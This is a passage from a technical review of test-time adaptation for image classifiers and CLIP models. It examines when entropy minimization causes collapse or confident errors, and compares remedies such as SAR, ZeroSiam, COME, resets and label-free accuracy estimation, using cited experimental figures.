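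Balancing the classes may not be the only way to break the loop. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes collapse to samples with large gradients and introduces SAR, a method that does not balance predicted classes. On the heaviest fog, with images sorted by class, entropy minimization lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 33.6% to 2.6%. SAR's entropy filter alone left it at 2.4%, but adding its search for stable parameter values raised it to 49.3%. A vision transformer did not collapse on the same fog, and Tent raised its accuracy from 47.4% to 69.3%.

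Nielen and colleagues tested the rival explanation by ranking samples by the size of their initial gradient and adapting to different parts of the ranking. The outcome was about the same for each part. This counts against the idea that a fixed set of samples causes collapse, but the ranking was made at the start, so it doesn't account for gradients that become large during adaptation.

The size of the skew is also a poor predictor on its own, because the confidence of the dominant class matters too. In the toy example, the first update went the wrong way once the model labelled 78% of the patches normal. If the normal patches have logits of −3 instead of −5, the model is still 95% confident about them, but each one affects the update four times as much, and the first update goes the wrong way at 63%.

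A model can also entrench errors when its predictions aren't skewed toward any class. Shamsi and colleagues point out that entropy stays the same when the probabilities of different classes are swapped. A model that mistakes wolves for huskies as often as huskies for wolves predicts each class at the right rate. If all classes were equally common, DSBR would give both classes a weight of 1, and entropy minimization would still reinforce the confusion.

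Nielen and colleagues say that the skew itself results from displaced features. The skew therefore seems to be the step through which displacement leads to collapse, and a useful place to intervene, rather than the root cause.

### When tumours really are rare

The equal weights suit Camelyon because its labelled patches are balanced by design. *WILDS* kept nearly all the tumour patches and then drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled patches from the same hospitals without this balancing, and about 95% of the patches in a real slide are normal.

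With true shares of 95% normal and 5% tumour, a perfect model would give DSBR weights of 0.53 for normal and 10 for tumour. If the model is equally confident about both classes, their pulls on the shift cancel and the shift does not change, so these weights do not force the model to label half the patches tumour.

False alarms are the greater danger. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patches contain tumour, and the model detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the normal patches. It then labels 685 patches as tumour, of which 285 (42%) are normal. DSBR gives each patch labelled tumour about 14 times the weight of a patch labelled normal.

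Small batches add noise to the weights. If 5% of patches are tumours, about one in five batches of 32 contains none. If the model has predicted no tumours for a long time, the running average approaches zero, and the next patch it labels tumour can receive a weight of up to 160.

Nielen and colleagues did not test lasting imbalance on its own. In their closest experiment, they sorted the ImageNet-C images by class, so each batch contained mostly one class, but all classes were equally common overall. DSBR with its default running average fell from 64.4% to 42.2% on the vision transformer, below Tent's 53.0%. With the slower average, it reached 56.2%. Their medical results do not isolate the effect of lasting imbalance either, because balanced accuracy weights every class equally, however rare.

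Skin lesions provide a more direct test, since a lesion often covers only a small part of a photograph. Wang and colleagues adapted a model that outlines objects from a text description, and measured how well its outlines matched the true ones with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They trained on confident pseudo-labels instead of entropy, with and without equal total weight for lesion and background:

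| Adaptation on skin lesions | Dice score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.486 |
| Tent | 0.427 |
| Pseudo-labels, unbalanced | 0.003 |
| Pseudo-labels, balanced | 0.587 |

Before adaptation, the pixels labelled background had about 17 times as much influence on the entropy gradient as those labelled lesion. Equal weights therefore helped even though the true classes were unequal. The effect may not carry over fully to DSBR, because the pseudo-label loss behaves differently. With equal weights in the shared-shift model, correct pseudo-labels hold the shift at zero, but entropy does so only if the predictions are more than about 82% confident. Below that, a small disturbance grows.

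Balancing did not help everywhere. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) tried sampling target images equally from each pseudo-label on Office-Home, where class proportions shifted between domains, but dropped the idea after it lowered per-class accuracy by about 1%.

Training on the unlabelled hospital patches also gave mixed results. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports 82.0% accuracy at a new hospital without unlabelled data and 67.7% when the model also trained on pseudo-labels for that hospital's patches. The class imbalance may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Noisy Student method reached 86.7% with the same patches while updating its pseudo-labels much more slowly.

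A safer approach is to balance the classes during training and then restore their true proportions. *RLSbench* (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of source and target data and found widespread failures when class shares changed. Its remedy is to balance the data by pseudo-label during training, then adjust the final classifier to an estimate of the target's class shares. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the shares changed greatly, and it made less than half a point of difference when they stayed the same. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) instead adds a loss term that pulls the predictions toward a class distribution known in advance, which need not be uniform.

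Both approaches need a good estimate of how common tumours are, which the model's predictions alone can't provide. If the model labels 85% of patches normal, the clinic may have few tumours, or a new stain may be causing the model to miss most of them. A pathologist could tell these cases apart by labelling 100 randomly chosen patches, which would contain about 15 tumours in the first case and, at a hospital like hospital 5, about 50 in the second.

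## Models that start out wrong on most of the target data

A source model's accuracy before adaptation does not reliably predict whether entropy minimization will help. In experiments on corrupted photographs, some models gain more than 20 points from a starting accuracy below 10%, while others fall from above 50% to about 5%. The tumour classifier that collapsed at hospital 5 was right on at most 65% of the patches before adaptation, and the coloured-digit model fell from 72% to 67%. Taken alone, those two cases suggest the simpler rule that the source model must be mostly right.

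### Removing every image the model gets right

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested whether Tent needs any correct predictions. They took ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise at severity level 3 of 5 and split them into an adaptation set and a held-out set. From copies of the adaptation set, they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top k guesses. They then ran Tent on the remaining images for up to 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out set.

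| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.38 points |
| True class was the top guess | 10.50 points |
| True class was in the top ten | 7.88 points |

In the middle row, every prediction in the adaptation set was wrong at the start, yet Tent kept 85% of its gain. In the last row, the true class had a probability below 1/11 on every image, and Tent still kept almost two thirds of its gain.

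The model was also most confident on the removed images, which it had classified correctly. They made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images must have averaged about 3.65. EATA discards images with entropy above a threshold, usually 2.76 for 1,000 classes, so it would have discarded a typical remaining image. When Press and colleagues removed low-entropy images instead of correctly classified ones, accuracy again rose almost as much as with the full set.

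The starting accuracy of 45% suggests that the gain didn't come from normalizing with batch statistics, which doesn't depend on predictions. Tan and colleagues' unadapted network was only 27.6% accurate on images with moderate noise, so if the two networks and the noise are comparable, the 45% already includes the benefit of renormalization.

This result probably would not carry over to two classes. In the toy models with two classes and a single adjustable shift, adapting on mistakes alone would usually make the more common mistake even more common. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer can still be partly informative. Making a network more certain that a noisy photograph of a husky shows a wolf may strengthen features that separate dogs and wolves from trucks, and these features would help with other noisy photographs. This explanation is plausible, but Press and colleagues did not test it.

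In *SPeaR*, Dip and Etemad (2026) also doubt that confident predictions are the best to learn from. Their method skips a batch if its average entropy is below a threshold, and otherwise stops lowering the entropy once the average reaches that threshold. They report that repeatedly minimizing the entropy of confident predictions led to over-optimization and confirmation bias, and they contrast this with EATA's preference for confident samples. However, their rule uses batch averages, so a confident mistake in an uncertain batch still affects the update.

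### The same test under harder conditions

In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher version of the removal test. At the highest severity, they adapted to one image at a time, using only images that the source model had misclassified, and then measured accuracy on all the images. Tent lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%, averaged over five networks and four groups of corruptions.

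It lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of network and corruption group. The five exceptions all used one of two vision transformers, ViT-Base or ViT-Small. The table compares some of these results with Tent's accuracy when it adapted to all the images, also one at a time. The ResNet-50 here uses group normalization, which standardizes each image's features separately.

| Network and corruption | No adaptation | Tent, all images | Tent, misclassified images only |
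| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, noise | 18.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, digital | 33.9 | 37.9 | 28.1 |
| ViT-Base, noise | 8.1 | 28.8 | 0.2 |
| ViT-Base, blur | 28.4 | 51.7 | 42.9 |
| ViT-Base, digital | 41.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |

Correct predictions clearly matter here. On noise, removing them turned a 21-point gain for ViT-Base into a complete collapse. But on blur, ViT-Base gained 14.5 points from images it had initially misclassified, which agrees with Press and colleagues.

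The two experiments differ in severity, batch size and network, so they don't show which of these made the correct predictions more important. ZeroSiam, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, averaged 52.5% when it adapted to all the images and 52.0% when it adapted only to misclassified ones. The misclassified images must therefore contain nearly all the information that ZeroSiam can use, so Tent's failure on them has more to do with its objective than with a lack of useful data.

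### Starting accuracy is a poor predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested the five networks under ordinary conditions, with shuffled images in batches of 64. The table lists each network's accuracy on the most severe noise, ordered by starting accuracy.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | ZeroSiam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Small | 1.8 | 0.5 | 22.2 | 24.2 |
| ViT-Base | 8.1 | 29.0 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
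| ResNet-50, group norm | 18.6 | 5.5 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 23.7 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Swin-Tiny | 25.8 | 24.2 | 41.8 | 43.1 |

Tent raised accuracy most for the network with the second-lowest starting accuracy and slightly lowered it for the network with the highest. EATA and ZeroSiam, which both minimize entropy, raised ViT-Small's accuracy from below 2% to above 20%. Entropy minimization can therefore still help a model that starts out wrong on almost all of the images.

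The outcome can vary just as much within one network. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted ViT-Base to single images at the highest severity. Tent raised accuracy from 8.2% to 43.3% with impulse noise but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.0% with shot noise, which looks similar. The group-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.2% on pixelated images. On fog, the corruption that led another network to label nearly everything "geyser", its accuracy fell from 33.6% to 1.4%.

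A higher starting accuracy doesn't prevent this either. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions at medium severity, Tent lowered the same ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%.

When a model misclassifies almost every image, repairing the images may work better than adapting the model. A standard ResNet-50 was 2.2% accurate on severe Gaussian noise. DDA, which uses a separate image-generating model to clean up each image, raised this to 32.1% without changing the classifier. But it lowered accuracy on fog from 24.4% to 17.2%. It was also much slower than Tent in a speed test, taking about 40 hours for 50,000 images, compared with under two minutes.

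### Normalization and batch size

The standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which computes its statistics over all the images in a batch. On severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy before adaptation is 2.2%, compared with 18.0% for the group-normalized version. Yet Niu and colleagues found that Tent worked well on the batch-normalized network when classes were evenly mixed, and made the group-normalized network less accurate than it was without adaptation.

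A likely reason is that entropy minimization starts from an accuracy above 2.2%, because Tent first replaces the stored normalization statistics, which alone can correct many predictions. Across all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, Dip and Etemad measured 19.2% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-50 and 38.8% with Tent in batches of 256. Tan and colleagues got 33.7% at the same severity by replacing the statistics alone. If the two set-ups are comparable, about three quarters of the gain comes from the new statistics. A group-normalized network has no stored statistics to replace, so Tent starts from the source model's own predictions.

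This advantage depends on a representative batch. The next table gives Tent's accuracy in Dip and Etemad's tests, converted from their error rates. Only the batch size changed between rows.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Batches of 4 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.9 | 41.7 | 75.7 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6 | 5.4 | 46.6 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 19.2 | 21.5 | 36.6 | 38.8 |

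On CIFAR-100-C, the same source model ended at 5% or 68%. With small batches, Tent's normalization statistics are noisier and each update is based on fewer images. These tests do not separate the two effects.

Class order causes similar problems. If a batch contains mostly one class, its statistics reflect both that class and the corruption, so normalization can remove the features that distinguish the class. With images sorted by class, Tent lowered the batch-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 1.2%. With single images, accuracy fell to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes. Mixed corruptions also cause problems because one set of statistics has to fit them all.

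Niu and colleagues therefore recommend group normalization, or the layer normalization that vision transformers use, for such conditions. These layers normalize each image independently of the rest of the batch, but they do not make entropy minimization safe. When adapting on one image at a time, Tent lowered the group-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 18.0% to 2.5%, and it lowered accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions.

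SPeaR is designed to keep the benefit of batch statistics while relying on them less. It mixes the stored statistics with those of the current batch, leaves the original weights unchanged, and inserts a few scales and shifts between stages of the network. It also penalizes large corrections and an uneven distribution of predicted classes. With batches of 4, it reached 34.1% on ImageNet-C and 58.1% on CIFAR-100-C. Because SPeaR combines several changes, the contribution of each one can't be determined from these figures.

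### Large gradients and features that point to one class

To see how collapse unfolds, Niu and colleagues tracked the gradient size of the group-normalized ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise at two severities. At medium severity, the gradient stayed in a stable range. At the highest severity, it rose sharply and then fell almost to zero as the model came to predict a single class. The final drop is expected because fully certain predictions have no entropy gradient.

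The SAR paper concludes that some samples produce large, noisy gradients that disrupt adaptation. No single gradient-size threshold would suit every network and corruption, because typical sizes differ between them. SAR instead filters by entropy, for which a threshold is easier to set because entropy always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes. This filter removes some samples with large gradients but leaves others.

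To limit the damage from the rest, SAR looks for parameter values around which entropy changes slowly:

1. Compute the entropy gradient g at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a small fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, which is ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

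A bad update changes the model's predictions less in a flat region. When adapting to one image at a time, SAR raised the group-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 18.0% to 23.4%, while Tent lowered it to 2.5%.

Niu and colleagues then looked for signs of collapse inside the network. They define two measures on the features that enter the final classifier. Redundancy is high when different features rise and fall together, so that they carry the same information. Inequity measures whether the average feature vector favours particular classes. If p′ is the classifier's prediction for this average, then

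inequity = log C − H(p′),

where C is the number of classes. It is zero if the average image could equally well belong to any class. With 1,000 classes, it reaches 6.9 if the classifier assigns the average to one class with certainty.

Inequity and redundancy were both higher at the highest severity before adaptation began. During the failed run, inequity grew faster and faster from early on, while redundancy stayed level until the model collapsed, then rose sharply. At medium severity, both remained stable. The early rise in inequity resembles the growing skew in predicted classes at hospital 5, except that inequity is measured in the features instead of the predictions.

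The extended method, SAR², adds penalties for both measures. Applying them directly to a batch would be harmful when images arrive sorted by class, because the average should then favour that class. SAR² instead keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and computes the penalties from these averages, so each class counts once however often it appears. The table shows accuracy on single images at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

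| Method | ResNet-50, group norm | ViT-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| SAR | 34.5 | 56.3 |
| SAR² | 53.8 | 67.4 |

SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR. It also used a learning rate four to five times as high, so the penalties may help partly by making faster updates safe.

The improvement supports the idea that biased features contribute to collapse and don't just accompany it. The evidence about gradients is weaker. Nielen and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the model adapted on samples with large or small initial gradients, and the rise in gradients that Niu and colleagues observed could result from the growing bias.

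### Inflated scores and a dominant direction

ZeroSiam targets two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the model. The model can enlarge all its logits, or it can add the same pattern to every image's logits so that they all point toward one class. Chen and colleagues observed both in the group-normalized ResNet-50 as Tent's accuracy fell on images with heavy snow. The logits grew rapidly, and their average across images accounted for a larger share of their size.

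ZeroSiam inserts one small linear layer between the features and the final classifier, and computes each prediction both with and without it. The layer starts as the identity, so the two predictions are equal at first. The loss is

L = H(p with layer) + D(p with layer, p without layer),

where D is a symmetric measure of how much the two distributions differ. The model treats the prediction without the layer as a fixed target when it computes the update, and uses that prediction as its answer.

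Suppose the prediction without the layer is 60/40. If the layer sharpens it to 90/10, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33. But the term that measures the difference between the two predictions adds 0.54, so the total loss rises from 0.67 to 0.86. With 60/40 as the target, the loss is lowest at about 69/31, which allows only a moderate increase in confidence. A simple layer can learn shortcuts quickly, and the difference term then penalizes them.

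ZeroSiam's loss still allows collapse, although Chen and colleagues argue that the design rules it out. If both predictions give the same class with certainty for every image, the entropy and the difference between the predictions are both zero, so collapse still minimizes the loss. Their proof that entropy stays above a positive minimum assumes that the prediction without the layer has not already collapsed. ZeroSiam does make collapse harder to reach, and it avoided collapse in their tests.

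An ablation suggests that the difference between the two predictions matters more than what the layer learns. With ViT-Base on images sorted by class, Tent scored 47.3% and ZeroSiam scored 64.1%. When the layer was fixed to the identity plus random noise, ZeroSiam still scored 60.7%. It took no longer to run than Tent.

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) tested whether filtering alone could prevent these problems. They adapted a model to snowy images with Tent, discarding the highest-entropy images and varying how many they kept. With or without the filter, accuracy rose briefly and then dropped as the model became overconfident. Filtering doesn't change the objective, which still rewards unlimited certainty on the remaining samples.

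EATA's success in the noise test above is consistent with this, because EATA does more than filter by entropy. When Chen and colleagues let EATA adapt only to misclassified single images, it averaged 33.5%, much better than Tent's 21.7% but only 4.5 points above no adaptation.

COME, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives the model an extra option that means "I don't know". It treats the exponentials of the K logits as evidence. With S as their sum, it assigns

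- (exp(z_k) − 1)/S to each class k, and
- K/S to "I don't know".

If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%, while COME assigns 76% to the leading class, nothing to the other and 24% to "I don't know". If the logits are 4 and 2, the softmax probabilities are the same, but COME assigns only 3% to "I don't know" because there is more total evidence. COME minimizes the entropy over the classes and "I don't know" together, so a model with little evidence can lower its entropy by assigning more probability to "I don't know".

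Without a further constraint, the model could still enlarge its logits until the extra option vanished. COME therefore blocks the part of each update that would change the length of the logit vector. This constraint accounts for most of the improvement. The table shows accuracy with ViT-Base at the highest severity.

| Objective | Average | Worst corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary entropy (Tent) | 52.8 | 10.6 |
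| "I don't know" option only | 52.7 | 10.4 |
| Fixed logit length only | 60.9 | 25.5 |
| Both | 61.2 | 51.7 |

The extra option had no effect by itself, but together with the constraint it doubled accuracy on the worst corruption. These results support Chen and colleagues' view that inflated logits are a large part of the problem. But COME does not help every model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which combined it with DeYO's sample selection, ViT-Small's accuracy on severe noise fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the group-normalized ResNet-50 barely changed.

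### Why accuracy rises first and falls later

Adaptation that helps at first can still fail if it continues for too long. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy first rose and then fell, and when it began to fall depended on the data.

They followed two properties of the features, using images from 16 broad classes:

- **Cluster quality.** They grouped the features into 16 clusters and computed the silhouette score, which for each image is (b − a)/max(a, b). Here a is the average distance to images in its own cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Tight, well-separated clusters score close to 1.
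- **Distance from the training data.** They matched each cluster centre with the average features of one class of clean images, choosing the pairs that gave the smallest average distance, and recorded that distance.

Cluster quality improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed close to the clean classes, and larger improvements in cluster quality correlated with larger gains in accuracy (0.70). As accuracy fell, the clusters moved away from those classes, and larger movements correlated with larger losses in accuracy (−0.79).

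This movement matters because Tent does not change the final classifier, whose boundaries still fit the features of the training data. A cluster can become tighter and still drift across one of these boundaries, which puts all its images in the wrong class. The error would not show up in the silhouette score or the entropy.

Press and colleagues illustrate why the starting point matters with a simulation in which points move toward cluster centres. When the centres started in the right places, each cluster ended up with one class, but when they started slightly off, the clusters looked good at first and ended up mixing classes. On this account, low starting accuracy is less harmful if the features are still near the right classes, as they may be on mildly noisy photographs, than if they are near wrong ones. The correlations are consistent with this account but do not prove that drift causes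 the loss, since a third factor could produce both.

Tent's accuracy doesn't always decline, and the number of images it has seen can't alone explain when a decline begins. According to Press and colleagues, earlier work found no loss of accuracy after Tent had seen 100 million CIFAR-10 images. But in the 50-round experiment by Lee, Das and colleagues, Tent had lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after about 7.5 million images.

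### Resetting the model

If adaptation helps at first and harms later, restarting it regularly is a simple safeguard. RDumb, a method from the same laboratory as *The Entropy Enigma*, uses EATA's two sample filters and restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64.

Resets on a fixed schedule can come too late. In the noise test above, the group-normalized ResNet-50 averaged 5.5% accuracy over sets of 50,000 images, or 782 batches each, so it must have collapsed well before a reset at step 1,000.

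SAR's entropy-based reset took effect only three times in the experiments of Niu and colleagues. But SAR collapsed when Zhang and colleagues used it to adapt a vision transformer to 15 corruptions in a row. Its accuracy fell from 52.0% on the first corruption to 0.1% by the tenth, and averaged 30.4% over the sequence. With COME's objective instead of ordinary entropy, SAR averaged 65.1% on the same sequence.

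Resetting also discards useful adaptation. In the same tests, Tent averaged 59.8% accuracy over the whole sequence of corruptions without resets, and 52.8% with a reset before each corruption. On snow, Tent lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 10.5% when it started from the source model, but reached 54.7% when it had already adapted to seven kinds of noise and blur. A model that is wrong on most snowy images can therefore learn to classify most of them correctly if it first adapts to other corruptions. The order of corruptions probably matters, but Zhang and colleagues report only this one.

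### Estimating accuracy without labels

A better-timed reset would need a way to tell whether the model is still accurate. Niu and colleagues mention TTA-Monitor, which tracks performance during adaptation and raises an alert when the model risks collapse. Their inequity measure could also serve as a warning, since it rises before the collapse and can be computed without labels.

Press and colleagues estimate the accuracy of the source model from how many predictions change during adaptation. Their reasoning is that a model with high accuracy already has well-separated clusters, so adaptation moves few images from one class to another. The procedure has four steps:

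1. Record the source model's predictions for 1,000 target images.
2. Adapt it with RDumb for 1,000 steps.
3. Find the images whose predicted class has changed, and add up their original confidence ranks, so that a confident prediction that flips counts more than an uncertain one.
4. Convert this total into an accuracy with a curve fitted on other, labelled datasets.

Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average. Estimates from the best competing method were off by 8.17, and those based on the model's average confidence alone were off by 26.02.

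The test included ImageNet-D, which has everyday objects in six styles. Its Quickdraw part contains rough sketches that the source model almost never recognizes. Several versions of the fitted curve missed the true accuracy on these sketches by exactly 0.79 points, which suggests that they all predicted zero accuracy and the model was right on about 0.8% of the sketches. The standard version was off by 2.57 points. These results show that label flips can reveal a near-total failure. They don't show whether adaptation can repair one, because Press and colleagues used ImageNet-D only to test the accuracy estimates.

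In an even more extreme case, on deliberately obscured images, average confidence was off by 99.90 points, so the model must have been almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. Label flips gave an estimate within 4.58 points, so adaptation must have changed a large share of these confident predictions, although the new answers could still be wrong.

The method did worst on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. True accuracy there is close to zero, so the 21.61-point error means the estimate was far too high. The model seems to have kept many of its wrong answers throughout adaptation, and the method treats such stability as a sign of accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, at most about five of the recorded predictions changed per dataset. A version of the curve refitted for CIFAR-10 was off by 16.64 points, because so few changes give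 almost no information about accuracy.

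## Image-text models that grow more confident in the wrong answer

The classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes from labelled images. CLIP learned from images paired with captions and takes its classes from text, so a user can name new ones without retraining it. Either the text or the image can therefore mislead the model. If a method combines a prediction from each and one is unreliable, the method can lower the entropy of the combined prediction by giving the unreliable one more weight.

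### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an image or a piece of text into a vector. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, describe how it classifies:

1. Put each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a dog", and encode the result as a text vector t_c.
2. Encode the image as a vector v.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between v and each text vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
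4. Divide the similarities by a temperature γ and turn them into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(cos(v, t_c)/γ) / Σ_k exp(cos(v, t_k)/γ).

A low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in confidence. With two classes and a temperature of γ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 give probabilities of 95% and 5%. If noise in the image swaps the two similarities, the model is 95% confident in the other class.

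Classes that share visual features can also cause confident mistakes. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a green sleeping bag on grass. Its colour, long shape and outdoor setting also fit the class "tank". If these shared features match the text vector for "tank" better, they can outweigh the features that only a sleeping bag has. Lowering the entropy then makes the model more certain of "tank".

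Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. It makes many random crops of an image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. If grass dominates most of the crops, the model will predict the same wrong class for them. Yet in tests by Yun and colleagues, TPT raised average accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants from 59.10% to 62.42%. Simply taking a vote among the confident crops reached 63.84%, so TPT's gain may come more from the crops than from minimizing entropy.

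### Tent's uneven effect on CLIP

Tent barely changes CLIP's average accuracy on corrupted images, but the average combines large gains and large losses. The table shows results from *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) at the highest severity.

| Images | No adaptation | Tent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, average | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-C, low contrast | 17.3 | 22.5 |
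| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, low contrast | 62.4 | 80.7 |

After Tent adapted CLIP to ImageNet-C, CLIP's wrong predictions clustered above 95% confidence. Its accuracy was 25% and its calibration error was 40%, so its average confidence was about 65% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the image encoder, which moves distorted images toward the nearest text vector, often the wrong one.

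Huang and colleagues report evidence that entropy is a useful signal. Entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.929 across batches, and Tent raised CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images from 25.51% to 26.94%. The correlation means that batches with more uncertain predictions tend to contain more errors, but confident predictions within a batch can still be wrong.

Mistakes can also accumulate. TPT normally resets the prompt to its original state after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. They attribute the collapse to early errors that later updates reinforced.

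### The weight at which one branch reverses the decision

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, study a model with two branches, one visual and one textual, which each give every class a logit. A small fusion module combines them with an adjustable visual weight α between 0 and 1:

fused logit = α × visual logit + (1 − α) × textual logit.

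Standard CLIP produces only one score per class, from the image and text together. Chen and colleagues do not specify how the textual branch gets its own scores.

To see when one branch overrules the other, compare the right class c with a wrong class j. Let δ_t be the textual logit of c minus that of j, and δ_v the same difference for the visual branch. The fused margin is

m = αδ_v + (1 − α)δ_t.

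Suppose the textual branch favours the right class and the visual branch the wrong one, so δ_t is positive and δ_v negative. The wrong class wins when m is below zero. Rearranging αδ_v + (1 − α)δ_t < 0 gives δ_t < α(δ_t − δ_v), and therefore

α > δ_t / (δ_t − δ_v).

With a textual margin of +2 and a visual margin of −6, the threshold is 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, so the visual branch reverses the decision if it has more than a quarter of the weight. If its margin were −1, it would need more than two thirds. The next table gives the results for margins of +2 and −6 with two classes.

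| Visual weight | Fused margin | Prediction | Confidence | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2.0 | Right | 88% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | +1.2 | Right | 77% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0 | Tie | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | −1.2 | Wrong | 77% | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | −4.4 | Wrong | 99% | 0.07 |

Moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the entropy from 0.54 to 0.07 and leaves the answer wrong. Entropy minimization pushes the weight in exactly this direction. The entropy gradient for the margin is −m p(1 − p), and raising α by a small amount changes the margin by −8 times that amount, so

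dH/dα = 8m p(1 − p).

At α = 0.4 the derivative of the entropy is about −1.7, so a gradient step raises the visual weight further. At α = 0.1 the derivative is positive, so a step lowers the weight and strengthens the right answer. For this one image, the outcome depends on whether the weight starts above or below 0.25. But even at the best weight for the right answer, the entropy is 0.37, five times the entropy at α = 0.8, where the model favors the wrong answer, because the unreliable branch has the larger margin.

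Chen and colleagues also prove that lowering the entropy preserves the right decision under three conditions. The new prediction must be more concentrated than the old one, keep the right class ahead of every other class, and stay close to the prediction the model would make on undamaged inputs. The last condition alone guarantees the right class if the prediction on undamaged inputs is right, but no one can check it during deployment because the undamaged inputs are unavailable.

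### Accuracy with degraded text

Chen and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and adapted only the fusion module, which has about 41,000 parameters. They degraded the prompts at four levels by changing context, wording and spelling, but not the class named. They tested a fifth, stronger level separately. To create joint shift, they combined the degraded prompts with the most severe image corruptions. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images.

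| Adaptation | Text degraded | Text degraded, strongest level | Both degraded | Both degraded, strongest text level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.97 | 25.48 | 21.68 | 9.66 |
| Entropy only | 55.40 | 22.11 | 21.68 | 9.40 |
| Entropy and diversity | 55.38 | 22.14 | 21.76 | 9.39 |
| Entropy, diversity and gate | 66.51 | 65.88 | 26.27 | 26.13 |

Entropy minimization lowered performance by 2.6 points when only the text was degraded, and by 3.4 points at the strongest level of degradation. It had almost no effect when both branches were degraded. The degraded prompts lowered performance far more than the adaptation did, and the adaptation mainly failed to recover that loss.

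### Wrong and more confident

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether adaptation entrenches errors, so Chen and colleagues also count wrong-more-confident events, in which the adapted model's answer is wrong and its confidence is higher than that of the fused prediction before adaptation. Under entropy-only adaptation, this happened for 46.50% of predictions with degraded text and 58.63% with both branches degraded.

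These rates come from a different test stream than the accuracies above. With degraded text, the entropy-only model misclassified 44.60% of the main benchmark's images, so an event rate of 46.50% would be impossible there. Its error rate on the separate stream was 56.03%.

| Separate stream | Error | Wrong and more confident | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text degraded, entropy only | 56.03 | 46.50 | 83% |
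| Text degraded, with gate | 34.53 | 28.21 | 82% |
| Both degraded, entropy only | 68.89 | 58.63 | 85% |
| Both degraded, with gate | 58.47 | 49.07 | 84% |

More than four fifths of the errors therefore came with increased confidence. The gate reduced the number of events mainly by reducing the number of errors. When an answer was still wrong, the model was almost as likely to have become more confident in it as without the gate. Chen and colleagues say the increase in correct answers does not fully explain the drop in events, but the last column suggests it explains nearly all of the drop.

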